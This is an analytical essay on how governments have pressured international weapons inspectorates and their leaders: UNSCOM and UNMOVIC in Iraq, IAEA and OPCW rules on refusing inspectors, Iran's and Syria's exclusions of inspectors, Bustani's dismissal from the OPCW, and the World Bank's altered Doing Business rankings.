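Iraq had tried to remove the Americans before the NSA took over the listening. In October 1997 the Security Council split over a resolution on Iraqi obstruction, with Russia among those abstaining. Butler believed the split showed Iraq that the permanent members were no longer united and that it could expect Russian support.

On 29 October Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to the Council promising cooperation "provided that no individuals of American nationality shall participate" in UNSCOM's activities inside Iraq (United Nations, 1997). The ban covered inspections, interviews, and aerial and ground surveillance, according to the Acronym Institute. Aziz cited the slow progress of the inspections, which kept the embargo in place. He told Inter Press Service that an international body should not be dominated by any one nationality,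 least of all that of a hostile government.

UNSCOM had always refused to let Iraq choose its inspectors. Ekéus contrasted this with the IAEA's ordinary safeguards, under which a state could reject individual inspectors before they arrived. The Council held that Iraq had accepted the ceasefire terms and could not attach new conditions. On 12 November it unanimously adopted resolution 1137, which condemned the demand and restricted travel by the Iraqi officials responsible for the obstruction. Iraq ordered the Americans out the next day. Butler then withdrew most of the other inspectors, leaving a skeleton staff to look after the premises, so Iraq did not get an UNSCOM without Americans. That evening the Council's Chinese president read a statement condemning the expulsion "in the strongest possible terms".

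Russia persuaded Iraq to back down, and inspectors of all nationalities, including Americans, returned about a week later. Iraq had failed to change the staffing rule, but it had turned UNSCOM's composition into a subject of negotiation. Butler later complained that Russia had insisted on placing its own people in his office to watch him. He said he accepted one. Meanwhile, Aziz telephoned Annan directly with his complaints.

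Much of what Iraq said about UNSCOM was true. Americans held many of the key posts, the Pentagon was paying at least one leading inspector, and recordings of Saddam's bodyguards were already going abroad. American hostility was also real. Butler himself came to think that Washington might refuse to lift sanctions even if he reported that Iraq had disarmed, because it wanted Saddam gone. In 1998 he obtained a private assurance from a member of President Clinton's cabinet that Washington would lift them in that case, but his talks in Baghdad broke down before he passed it on.

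The demand was also convenient for Iraq. Removing the Americans would have grounded the U-2 and taken many of the best people from the teams investigating concealment. Iraq had admitted American inspectors for six years, and it did not offer to accept equally skilled replacements. It also did not object to lent intelligence officers in general, since the ban did not cover a senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet-era intelligence service, whom Russia had sent. If Iraq had been worried about information reaching foreign services, a rule on where recordings could go would have addressed that better. Expelling Americans might have removed the technicians who ran the hidden antennas, but tapes could still have gone to Britain and Israel.

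By then Iraq was concealing less than UNSCOM believed. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which Duelfer headed when it published its main report, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991. Iraq had still lied for years about what it had made, and it went on withholding documents. But the finding fits Coe and Vaynman's view that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections largely to protect the regime, which it had more reason to do as UNSCOM listened in on the president's guards.

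Iraq stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October. UNSCOM's staff left just before the December bombing and never went back. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said that the spying reports might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

### UNMOVIC's rules

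In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so most of them knew the old arrangement first-hand. In December the Security Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) set out the changes.

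| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mainly national governments, which lent and paid the staff | The United Nations, including UN contracts for outside experts called up for a mission |
| Free loans of staff | Normal | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval |
| Recruitment | Expertise first, from a few countries | Competence and integrity, from "the broadest possible geographical base" |
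| Training | Preparation in Bahrain for each mission | Standing courses in weapons technology, civilian industry, safety and Iraqi sensitivities |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with governments through several channels | One-way, through the chairman and a single office |

The cultural courses responded to Aziz's complaint to Annan that UNSCOM's inspectors behaved like "cowboys". The plan also let UNMOVIC receive intelligence from governments but not give them any information in return. The head of the office that received it had to assess it critically and show it only to people the chairman named. UNMOVIC could still ask governments to clarify their reports or tell them what kind of information would be useful. Such requests reveal something about what inspectors are looking for, but far less than a recording or a debriefing.

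The plan also made one UNMOVIC division responsible for installing and maintaining all equipment. This mattered more to the problem of hidden antennas than who paid the inspectors, as long as the division's technicians understood the equipment that governments supplied. UNMOVIC's money came from a small share of Iraq's oil sales, so no donor could cut it off.

Governments kept their influence over top appointments. With strong American support, Annan nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, but the Security Council would not agree. It settled on Hans Blix, a Swede who had headed the IAEA. In 2000 the Washington Institute reported that Blix was resisting Council members who wanted to placate Iraq by keeping out experienced arms inspectors.

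UNMOVIC did lose experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for UN posts. Borrowing staff from governments had been a quick way to get specialists whom no UN body could keep on its payroll. UNSCOM's first chemical team was in Iraq within weeks of resolution 687, whereas UNMOVIC had to recruit and train people before it could send them. This delay prevented no inspections, because Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until late 2002.

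UNSCOM had obtained some of its best leads by taking U-2 film to Israel and studying it with Israeli analysts, who could then tell the inspectors what else they knew. Under the one-way rule, UNMOVIC could not readily have done the same. As late as March 2003, the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on intelligence and recruitment might hinder inspections.

### The inspections of 2002–03

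UNMOVIC's inspectors began work in Iraq on 27 November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion, and left on 18 March 2003. They carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. They found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which had far more people and free access to the country, later reached much the same conclusion about stockpiles.

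The United States tried to influence the inspections before they started. An early American draft of resolution 1441, which sent the inspectors back to Iraq, would have let permanent members of the Security Council place representatives on inspection teams. This provision would have restored part of the UNSCOM system, but the Council left it out. Blix later wrote that Vice-President Dick Cheney told him in October 2002 that the United States was ready to discredit the inspections if they got in the way of disarming Iraq.

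Blix's reports did not consistently favor either side. In January 2003 he told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and American officials quoted this with approval. In February he questioned part of the evidence Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented, saying that truck movements at a suspected chemical site might have been routine. In March he said the remaining work would take months. He also tested the intelligence he received by sending teams to the sites identified in it. He later said they had found something at only three of those sites, and no banned weapons at any.

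It is hard to say how much of this independence UNMOVIC owed to its staffing rules. The Congressional Research Service also pointed to the inspectors' unimpeded access, private interviews and better technology, and thought the threat of military strikes had probably made Iraq more compliant. Blix was 74 and had little to fear for his career. But the rules did remove two means of pressure that Washington had held over UNSCOM. Washington could no longer recall a senior inspector by ending a loan, and UNMOVIC did not depend on the NSA to tell it what its own instruments had recorded. The United States and Britain could still disregard the inspectors' findings, and did so when they invaded Iraq.

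## Iran, Syria and the right to refuse individual inspectors

Under ordinary IAEA safeguards, a government may reject any inspector the agency proposes, and it may later withdraw its consent to one it has accepted (de-designation). Iraq had no such right in 1997, because the Security Council had imposed UNSCOM on a defeated state. Where governments have this right, they can remove the inspectors most likely to find violations without breaking any rule or bribing or threatening anyone. Inspectors can then keep making visits but miss the violations.

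### How an IAEA inspector wins acceptance

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign a safeguards agreement based on a model text called INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reproduces the model text's rules for designating inspectors. Under paragraph 85 of the model text, the Director General writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and other relevant particulars. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, and the Director General may designate only officials it has accepted.

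Paragraph 9 lets the state object, without giving a reason, when it receives the proposal or "at any other time after a designation has been made". The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action".

That last safeguard has several gaps. The clause covers the "repeated refusal" to accept designations, so a state that withdraws its consent to eight inspectors on one day could argue that its refusal was not repeated. It could also point to the inspectors who remain and deny that it has impeded inspections. And the agreement does not define "appropriate action", so the governments on the Board have to agree on what to do.

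The Board has stronger powers elsewhere in the agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has put online. It can call on a state to act without delay when a step is essential and urgent. It can also report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Most other disputes can go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. The agency could in principle ask them whether a state that bars its experts is still meeting another duty in paragraph 9, to ensure that inspectors "can effectively discharge their functions". Inspections would have to continue without those experts while the arbitrators deliberated.

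A second model text, the Additional Protocol of 1997, made acceptance the default. Once the Director General notifies a state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the state has three months to reject that person. If it does not answer, the inspector counts as designated. The IAEA prefers this method because slow replies can disrupt its planning, and many states follow it without being obliged to.

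The change was modest. A state could no longer stall by not replying, but it kept its veto, since the Director General must still withdraw a designation at the state's request. The draft that the secretariat submitted to the Board in May 1996 had allowed states two months to reply, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The secretariat had concluded that it needed new legal authority to simplify designation, but thought it could already insist on long-term visas where it needed them for unannounced inspections.

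Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025, according to a table in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency therefore needs Iran to expressly accept each new inspector. Ratification would have made it easier to appoint replacements, but Iran could still have removed inspectors.

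### What the veto is for

The rule is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a Board memorandum, already included the 30-day deadline for a state's reply, the right to object at any time and the referral of repeated refusals. The memorandum was a guide for negotiators, and its terms became binding only when a state accepted them in an agreement.

The Board was also considering a proposal to let an inspected country, or a country that had supplied the nuclear material or equipment, ask for an inspector of its choosing on the team. A competing proposal would have allowed only regular agency officials to inspect. The Board deferred both. The first would have given governments far more influence than a veto does, because it would have brought the two interested parties into the team, much as in Korea. A veto only lets a state keep inspectors out,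 though a state that uses it often enough can still shape the team.

The memorandum does not explain why states should have the veto, and the negotiating record of the Additional Protocol does not settle the question. Rosenthal and colleagues organise their history of the negotiations around twelve major issues, and the designation of inspectors is not one of them. But the record does show that governments worried about what inspectors would do with their secrets. Japan observed in 1996 that the agency would receive far more confidential information than before. Brazil doubted that anyone could prosecute an inspector who disclosed secrets after leaving the agency. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to oversee the inspectors.

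The final text contains neither the German nor the Korean idea. It obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime", approved and reviewed by the Board, for protecting secrets, including rules for staff and procedures for alleged breaches. A government that doubts such remedies has good reason to want the right to refuse foreign experts it distrusts, because it cannot take back what they learn. This is probably the best case for the right, even if the negotiators did not put it that way. The worry was realistic, since UNSCOM inspectors were recording the radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards while these talks went on.

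### A list agreed in advance

The Chemical Weapons Convention still lets states refuse individual inspectors, but makes it harder to do so at short notice. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors. Each person counts as designated unless the state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list.

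A state can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, that state may not seek to remove anyone named on the team.

| | IAEA model agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
| No answer | No designation | Inspector is designated | Inspector is designated |
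| Later objection | At any time | At any time | At any time, effective after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded for the team named in the notice |
| If refusals obstruct the work | Director General may refer repeated refusals to the Board | Same as the model agreement | Director-General must refer the issue to the Executive Council |
| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month, valid for at least a year | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |

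These limits matter because OPCW inspection notices name the inspectors, as IAEA notices do. For a routine inspection, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice at others, and the model agreement does not rule out an objection during that time. A state with something to hide could see that a particular specialist was coming and withdraw its consent to that person. Under the chemical weapons rules, it would have had to object at least a month earlier, before it knew about the visit. In the month after an objection, the OPCW could still announce one more inspection with that specialist on the team.

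The convention still does little to stop a state that plans its refusals in advance. Each state must accept enough inspectors for "availability and rotation", but this requirement concerns only their number. A state could meet it by accepting forty generalists and refusing the only two inspectors who understand a particular nerve agent. The Director-General would then have to argue that the refusals "otherwise" hampered the secretariat's work, and the Executive Council, which is also made up of governments, would decide what to do.

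### The American ban by nationality

The United States also excludes some inspectors. Its law bars nationals of countries it has designated as state sponsors of terrorism from carrying out inspections on American territory. Iran has been on that list since 1984, so the bar applies to any Iranian inspector, however well qualified or impartial.

Such a ban is hard to reconcile with the principle that international staff serve no government. It treats nationality as sufficient evidence of risk, as Iraq did when it tried to expel Americans from UNSCOM. When American officials criticise Iran for excluding Europeans, Iran can reply that the United States excludes Iranians.

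The ban probably does much less harm to verification, however. It is public and general, so an inspectorate can plan around it. It also applies before an inspector has spent years learning the country's plants, and it cannot be timed to punish the agency for a particular report. Few specialists are likely to come from the small number of listed states. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state that voluntarily accepts IAEA safeguards on some civilian facilities, so inspectors there are not looking for a secret weapons programme. This last point does not apply to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States had to destroy a large declared stockpile while inspectors watched.

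### Thirty-eight inspectors, then eight

Iran has repeatedly used its right to refuse inspectors. In 2006 it asked the IAEA to remove Chris Charlier, the Belgian who led its inspections in the country. In January 2007, weeks after the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran barred 38 inspectors at once. The agency said it still had enough inspectors to do its job. In 2010 Iran barred two more, accusing them of falsely reporting that equipment was missing from a laboratory. The agency said it had full confidence in them and stood by the report. Iran refused more inspectors in 2022.

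Iran removed another group of inspectors in September 2023, and the agency reacted much more strongly than it had in 2007. Diplomats said Iran had removed eight inspectors, all of them French or German, out of more than 100 designated for the country, which left only one enrichment expert on the team. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, did not give a total in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), but said Iran had removed "about one third of the core group" of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. He added that they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology, and that Iran had recently withdrawn its consent to another experienced inspector.

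Both figures can be correct. The eight inspectors were less than 8 per cent of the more than 100 people on the list, and they could also have been a third of a core group of about 24. Iran had removed almost five times as many inspectors in 2007, and the agency said then that it could manage without them.

Experienced inspectors can notice changes that a newcomer might miss. During an unannounced visit in January 2023 to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. The machines were enriching uranium to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran said that an inspector had made a mistake. To notice such a change, an inspector has to know how the pipes ran before and why a different arrangement would matter, because someone without that knowledge could count the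 centrifuges correctly, check the seals and report no problem.

The safeguards agreement offers no measure of this loss, because it counts inspection effort in man-days. For a plant that handles uranium enriched above 5 per cent, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the ceiling on routine inspection each year is

30 × √E man-days

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. The ceiling can't fall below 450 man-days. A man-day is one day on which one inspector has access for up to eight hours. An expert who has followed a centrifuge hall for a decade contributes one man-day, and so does a colleague on a first visit. A state could therefore admit inspectors for every man-day the agency requested while the chance of detecting a violation (τ in Coe and Vaynman's model) fell sharply.

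If only one expert is left, that person cannot be at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and Fordow on the same day, and nobody else on the team can check their judgement. Since notices name the inspectors, Iran would also know before most announced visits whether the expert was coming. The expert would know that Iran could end the assignment with a letter. That gives every remaining specialist a reason to avoid a quarrel, though there is no evidence that it changed anyone's reports.

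### Permitted, but in what manner?

Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the withdrawals, but complained that Iran had used its right in a way that directly and severely affected inspections. He called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented". Given what Iran had done in 2007, "unprecedented" is doubtful if it refers to the number of inspectors, but easier to defend if it refers to the expertise lost in one decision. He asked Iran to reconsider, which was about as much as he could do without the Board.

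Iran's foreign ministry said it was responding to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had just led a call at the Board for Iran to cooperate with the agency. The ministry accused them of abusing the Board for political purposes. Iran later told Grossi that it had acted within its rights but would look for ways to meet his request. In November 2024 it said it would consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The Board censured Iran days later, and Iran responded by expanding enrichment.

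The stated reason makes the 2023 case easier to classify than the 2010 case. Iran was penalising the agency for what the eight inspectors' governments had done, which is lawful refusal used as coercion. It did not accuse the inspectors of misreporting anything or passing on secrets. The timing also makes a sincere fear of espionage unlikely, because Iran had accepted these people earlier and probably did not discover within a week that all of them were spies. It may have had a more general worry about experts from states pressing for sanctions, but that would have been a reason to refuse them at the start or to propose equally skilled replacements.

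The agency is also partly responsible for its weakness here, because it relied heavily on inspectors from a few countries with poor relations with Iran for its knowledge of Iranian enrichment. UNSCOM had faced the same difficulty. An agency that trained enrichment specialists from many more countries would be less vulnerable to a state rejecting inspectors by nationality, but this would take years, and some governments would worry about spreading the knowledge.

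### From refusing names to refusing entry

In June 2025 the dispute over individual inspectors became a dispute over whether the IAEA could inspect at all. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left the country in early July. Some later returned to undamaged facilities, such as the power reactor at Bushehr.

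The agency has had no access to the key sites since then. Neither the war that began in February 2026 nor the memorandum of June 2026 had restored it by December 2026. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first attack began. After the bombing, the agency could no longer check where the uranium was, which even experienced inspectors can't do without access to the sites.

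Iran has justified its refusal partly by criticizing the inspectorate. Its officials say that Grossi's report to the Board in the spring of 2025 prepared the way for the Israeli attack, and that he failed to condemn the bombing of facilities under safeguards. Grossi replied that a decision to use force is political and that the report could hardly be a basis for one. He also said the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

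The Board's finding came one day before the attack, which gives Iran's complaint some force but doesn't show that the report was wrong or that anyone had dictated it. A captured agency trying to supply a pretext would also have had little reason to say publicly that it had no proof of a weapons effort. Iran's stronger point is that a correct finding can still help an enemy that is looking for a reason to attack. This gives an inspected state a motive to obstruct even honest inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman argued about Iraq.

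The second charge is that the agency leaks. Iranian officials have accused it of passing secrets to Israel and of exposing nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Paragraph 5 of the safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA to give information from inspections to any state, organisation or person, but allows it to give the Board specific information about a country to the extent that the agency's work requires. The Board consists of 35 governments, and its confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours. The source of a leak may therefore be a diplomat with no connection to the inspectorate.

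Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had violated this duty. Their review is now old, and the US Department of Energy paid for it. A spy inside the agency would try to leave no trace. Proving Iran's charge would require tying a particular document or name to a particular official and ruling out other sources, namely the Board and the foreign intelligence services that have penetrated Iran by other means. The agency also cannot easily clear itself, because of its duty of confidentiality.

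Some Iranians went further and threatened Grossi personally. In the summer of 2025 the hard-line newspaper *Kayhan* said he should be tried as an Israeli spy and executed. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations denied that his government was threatening Grossi or the inspectors. A newspaper can't carry out such a threat, but the threat might still worry an inspector considering an assignment in Iran.

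### Syria and one visa

Syria blocked a single expert by a different method, a visa refusal. It had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its weapons for destruction. The OPCW doubted that the declaration was complete. From 2014 a small group of its specialists, the Declaration Assessment Team, regularly consulted Syrian officials about the gaps. In the spring of 2021, when the OPCW was arranging the next round of consultations, Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert.

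Refusing a visa has the same effect as objecting to an inspector, but it bypasses the limits on objections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection takes effect only after 30 days and can't remove anyone from a team already named in an inspection notice, whereas an inspector without a visa can't travel. The drafters foresaw this and required states to issue multiple-entry visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors. That deadline can be enforced only through the organisation's governing bodies.

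Syria said it was ready to receive the rest of the team and that the secretariat was holding up the work over one person, whom Syria considered biased. The OPCW answered that an inspected state could not choose the team's members. Its legal argument was stronger than the IAEA's against Iran, because Security Council resolution 2118 of September 2013 required Syria to accept the personnel whom the OPCW or the United Nations designated. Syria therefore could not simply rely on the ordinary right to object.

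Full consultations stalled for more than two years. The secretariat sent written questions instead, and in 2023 it sent smaller teams to Syria for limited tasks. Written answers are a poor substitute for consultations, because officials have time to prepare them and inspectors can't ask to see another room. The OPCW had to choose between losing information immediately and losing control of its staffing. If it had replaced the expert, it could have resumed talks within weeks. But that would have shown the next specialist that asking awkward questions could end an assignment, and shown Syria that it could get an expert replaced by waiting.

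Outsiders cannot tell whether the expert had been unfair. Syria complained after years of consultations in which the team had kept finding inconsistencies, so the timing was convenient. Later events support the team's doubts about the declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 with the inconsistencies still unresolved. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new authorities promised to cooperate and admitted his experts that spring. The OPCW said it had information on more than 100 sites that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, far more than Assad's government had declared.

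## Pressure on the heads of secretariats: the OPCW in 2002 and the World Bank's Doing Business rankings

In 2002 the OPCW's member states removed their Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, at the insistence of the United States, their largest contributor. In 2021, by contrast, the OPCW refused to let Syria remove one technical expert. The head of a secretariat attracts more pressure than any single inspector because the head passes on findings, assigns staff and negotiates with governments that might join the treaty.

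### Seventeen votes, then forty-eight

Bustani became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. His government had asked him to stand, as he recalled in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all member states, renewed his appointment by acclamation. His second term was to run until 12 May 2005.

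Early in 2002 the United States told Bustani to resign. He later said that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, came to his office and gave him 24 hours to resign or "face the consequences", according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. On 28 February the American representative to the OPCW presented his government's criticisms and asked Bustani to resign, but he refused.

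The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget (Brugger 2002). The Acronym Institute described reports that Washington had threatened to stop paying its dues. American diplomats reportedly told other delegations that the threat covered the second half of the 2002 contribution and voluntary payments. Losing a fifth of the budget would have damaged inspections whoever was in charge, so even governments that thought well of Bustani had a reason to accept his dismissal.

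In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, to call for the resignation of the Director-General, José Bustani. The motion failed. The United States then had the full Conference meet in special session, and on 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect.

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
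| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Majority required | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of those voting for or against |
| Result | Motion failed | Bustani dismissed |

Support for the motion was no stronger in the Conference than in the Council. But an abstention, which had the same effect as a vote against in the Council, had no effect in the Conference, so the motion passed with the votes of 48 of the organisation's 145 members, about a third. The 17 votes in the Council would also have been enough under the Conference's rule, while under the Council's rule the motion would have failed in both bodies. Abstaining let a government avoid both endorsing the American charges and defying the organisation's largest funder. Brazil, Russia, China, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus voted against.

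### Mismanagement or Iraq

The United States said Bustani was a bad manager. Its statement to the special session, published by the OPCW (2002), accused him of an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement" and called his talk of a threat to the organisation's independence a façade. The United States also alleged poor financial control, demoralised staff and a habit of not consulting governments. The State Department said he had threatened inspections in five unnamed countries "for political ends". According to CBS News, OPCW officials replied that he had no power to order inspections, and they defended the anti-terrorism proposals that Washington accused him of making without consultation.

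Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while it was still refusing to admit UNMOVIC. If those inspectors had found nothing, the case for an invasion would have been weaker. One of Bolton's former deputies later supported part of this account. According to the Sun Journal, the deputy said Bolton felt Bustani "had to go", particularly because Bustani was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad.

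The deputy's recollection is the best evidence of motive because it comes from the American side, but it does not establish that Washington wanted to protect its plans for war. A government that wanted strict inspections could also have opposed Bustani's plan, because Iraq, as an ordinary member of the convention, would have gained the right to refuse individual inspectors and could have offered OPCW visits as a substitute for UNMOVIC's.

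The charge of mismanagement may also have been partly true. The OPCW later argued that some members had doubted Bustani's management as early as 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. He answered that they had a year to look for one, and that they found a successor within two months of dismissing him. No independent body ever investigated the charges, so it isn't possible to say how much of them was true.

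### Judgment 2232

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear him because the Director-General was not a "staff member" and the Conference had made a political decision rather than an administrative one. It also pointed out that he had skipped the internal appeals council.

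The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, adopted in May 2003 and delivered that July, rejected all three objections. A single sentence of the convention forbids the Director-General, the inspectors and other staff to take instructions from governments, so the judges treated the Director-General as an international civil servant like the rest. They held that dismissing such a person early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political. Bustani also did not have to go to the appeals council first, because he would have been asking a body set up under his own authority to review a decision of the Conference, and his successor would have had the final say.

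The judges accepted that the special session was properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers over the secretariat. But the Conference's reasons for dismissing Bustani were "extremely vague", they found, since its decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence". They reasoned that a fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation from governments. If the body that appoints the head could also end the term whenever it liked, officials would be exposed to "pressures and to political change", which the judges called an unacceptable violation of the principles on which international organisations work. They allowed dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after the accused had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing.

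The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It ordered the OPCW to pay his salary and allowances up to May 2005, less anything he had received on leaving, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme to assist developing countries.

Bustani had not asked to be reinstated, so he did not return to office. By the time of the judgment, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held the post for about a year, and a State Department spokesman had said he would do "an excellent job", according to the Arms Control Association. The unlawful removal had therefore achieved its purpose. The OPCW paid the damages from a budget funded by all its members, including the seven that had voted against the dismissal. The damages were small compared with the contribution that Washington had reportedly threatened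 to withhold, so the judgment would do little to deter a large contributor from trying again.

The ruling also has a weakness in principle. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. The head negotiates with governments and speaks for the organisation, and may be unable to do so after losing the trust of most members, even if blameless. The judges treated the matter almost entirely as a broken employment contract. Members can still decline to renew a head's term or can prove misconduct, but the rule may oblige them to keep an ineffective head for several years.

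No evidence has emerged that Bustani's dismissal altered an inspector's report. It did end his attempt to bring Iraq into the convention, which Iraq joined only in 2009. His successors also knew that he had been dismissed less than a year into his second term, despite a unanimous renewal.

### How China stayed in 78th place

The campaign against Bustani was public, but outsiders may see nothing when the head of a secretariat gives in to a government, or does what the government wants before it has to insist. A well-documented case from outside arms control involves the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, which ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank was grading the governments that own it, and many of them cared a great deal about their rank.

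Staff reported irregularities internally in June 2020, and in January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. It could not recover data from staff members' phones because the Bank wiped the phones when people left or changed devices.

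From mid-2017 until April 2018, the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital. Its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals. China, an important shareholder, was anxious about how the Bank would recalculate each country's share. It had also complained since May 2017 that its rank, 78th in the previous report, did not reflect its reforms.

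On 11 October 2017 the research department sent the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, a draft in which China had fallen to 85th. China's regulations had improved, but less than those of the countries near it in the ranking. On 16 October a leader of the *Doing Business* team approved the report for printing with China still 85th.

Over the next three days managers tried several ways of improving the result. Kim's aides asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. They also asked about Macao, but the team collected no data there. Georgieva took over on 18 October and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong's data. A member of the team then suggested scoring China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two. Staff found that this would also raise comparable countries, so it would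 not solve the problem. The head of the research department proposed publishing the real numbers with an explanation of why China had slipped.

The team's leaders instead looked for data points that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They found three, in the sections on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. For one, they raised China's score for a secured lending law that they had earlier marked down. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it. The three changes added almost a point to China's overall score and moved it up seven places, to the same rank as the year before.

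Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva, approved the changes with the words "Excellent work". The head of research said Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The weekend before publication, she collected a printed copy of the report from a manager's home. She told the investigators she had never visited the manager at home before and could not recall why she had thought it necessary.

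An outside expert could hardly have detected the manipulation from the published report, because each new figure was defensible by itself. Only the earlier draft and the emails could reveal that the managers had chosen the rank before looking for the figures.

### Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and the 2020 report

In its *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020), the World Bank said it had ordered a review of data changes in the last five reports. It recalculated the affected rankings at the same time. The ranks in the table come from that correction, and the details of the changes come from Machen and colleagues.

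| Economy and report | What changed | Rank without the change | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, credit and taxes | 85 | 78 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Legal rights index raised from 3 to 4; less time counted for complying with value added tax | 63 | 62 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Less time counted for tax, to match the Saudi change | 16 | 16 |
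| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms left out | 28 | 34 |

Saudi Arabia gained only one place overall, but the list of most improved countries was more coveted that year. The draft list had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then directed the work, sent an employee to Jordan to look for faults in its data. When the employee found none, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan's. Djankov said the idea came from two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied suggesting it.

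The investigators thought there were two possible motives. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that *Doing Business* measured, and a better result would make the advice look worth the money. Djankov had also predicted in a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019 that the country's performance would improve. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or any member of the Bank's board was involved.

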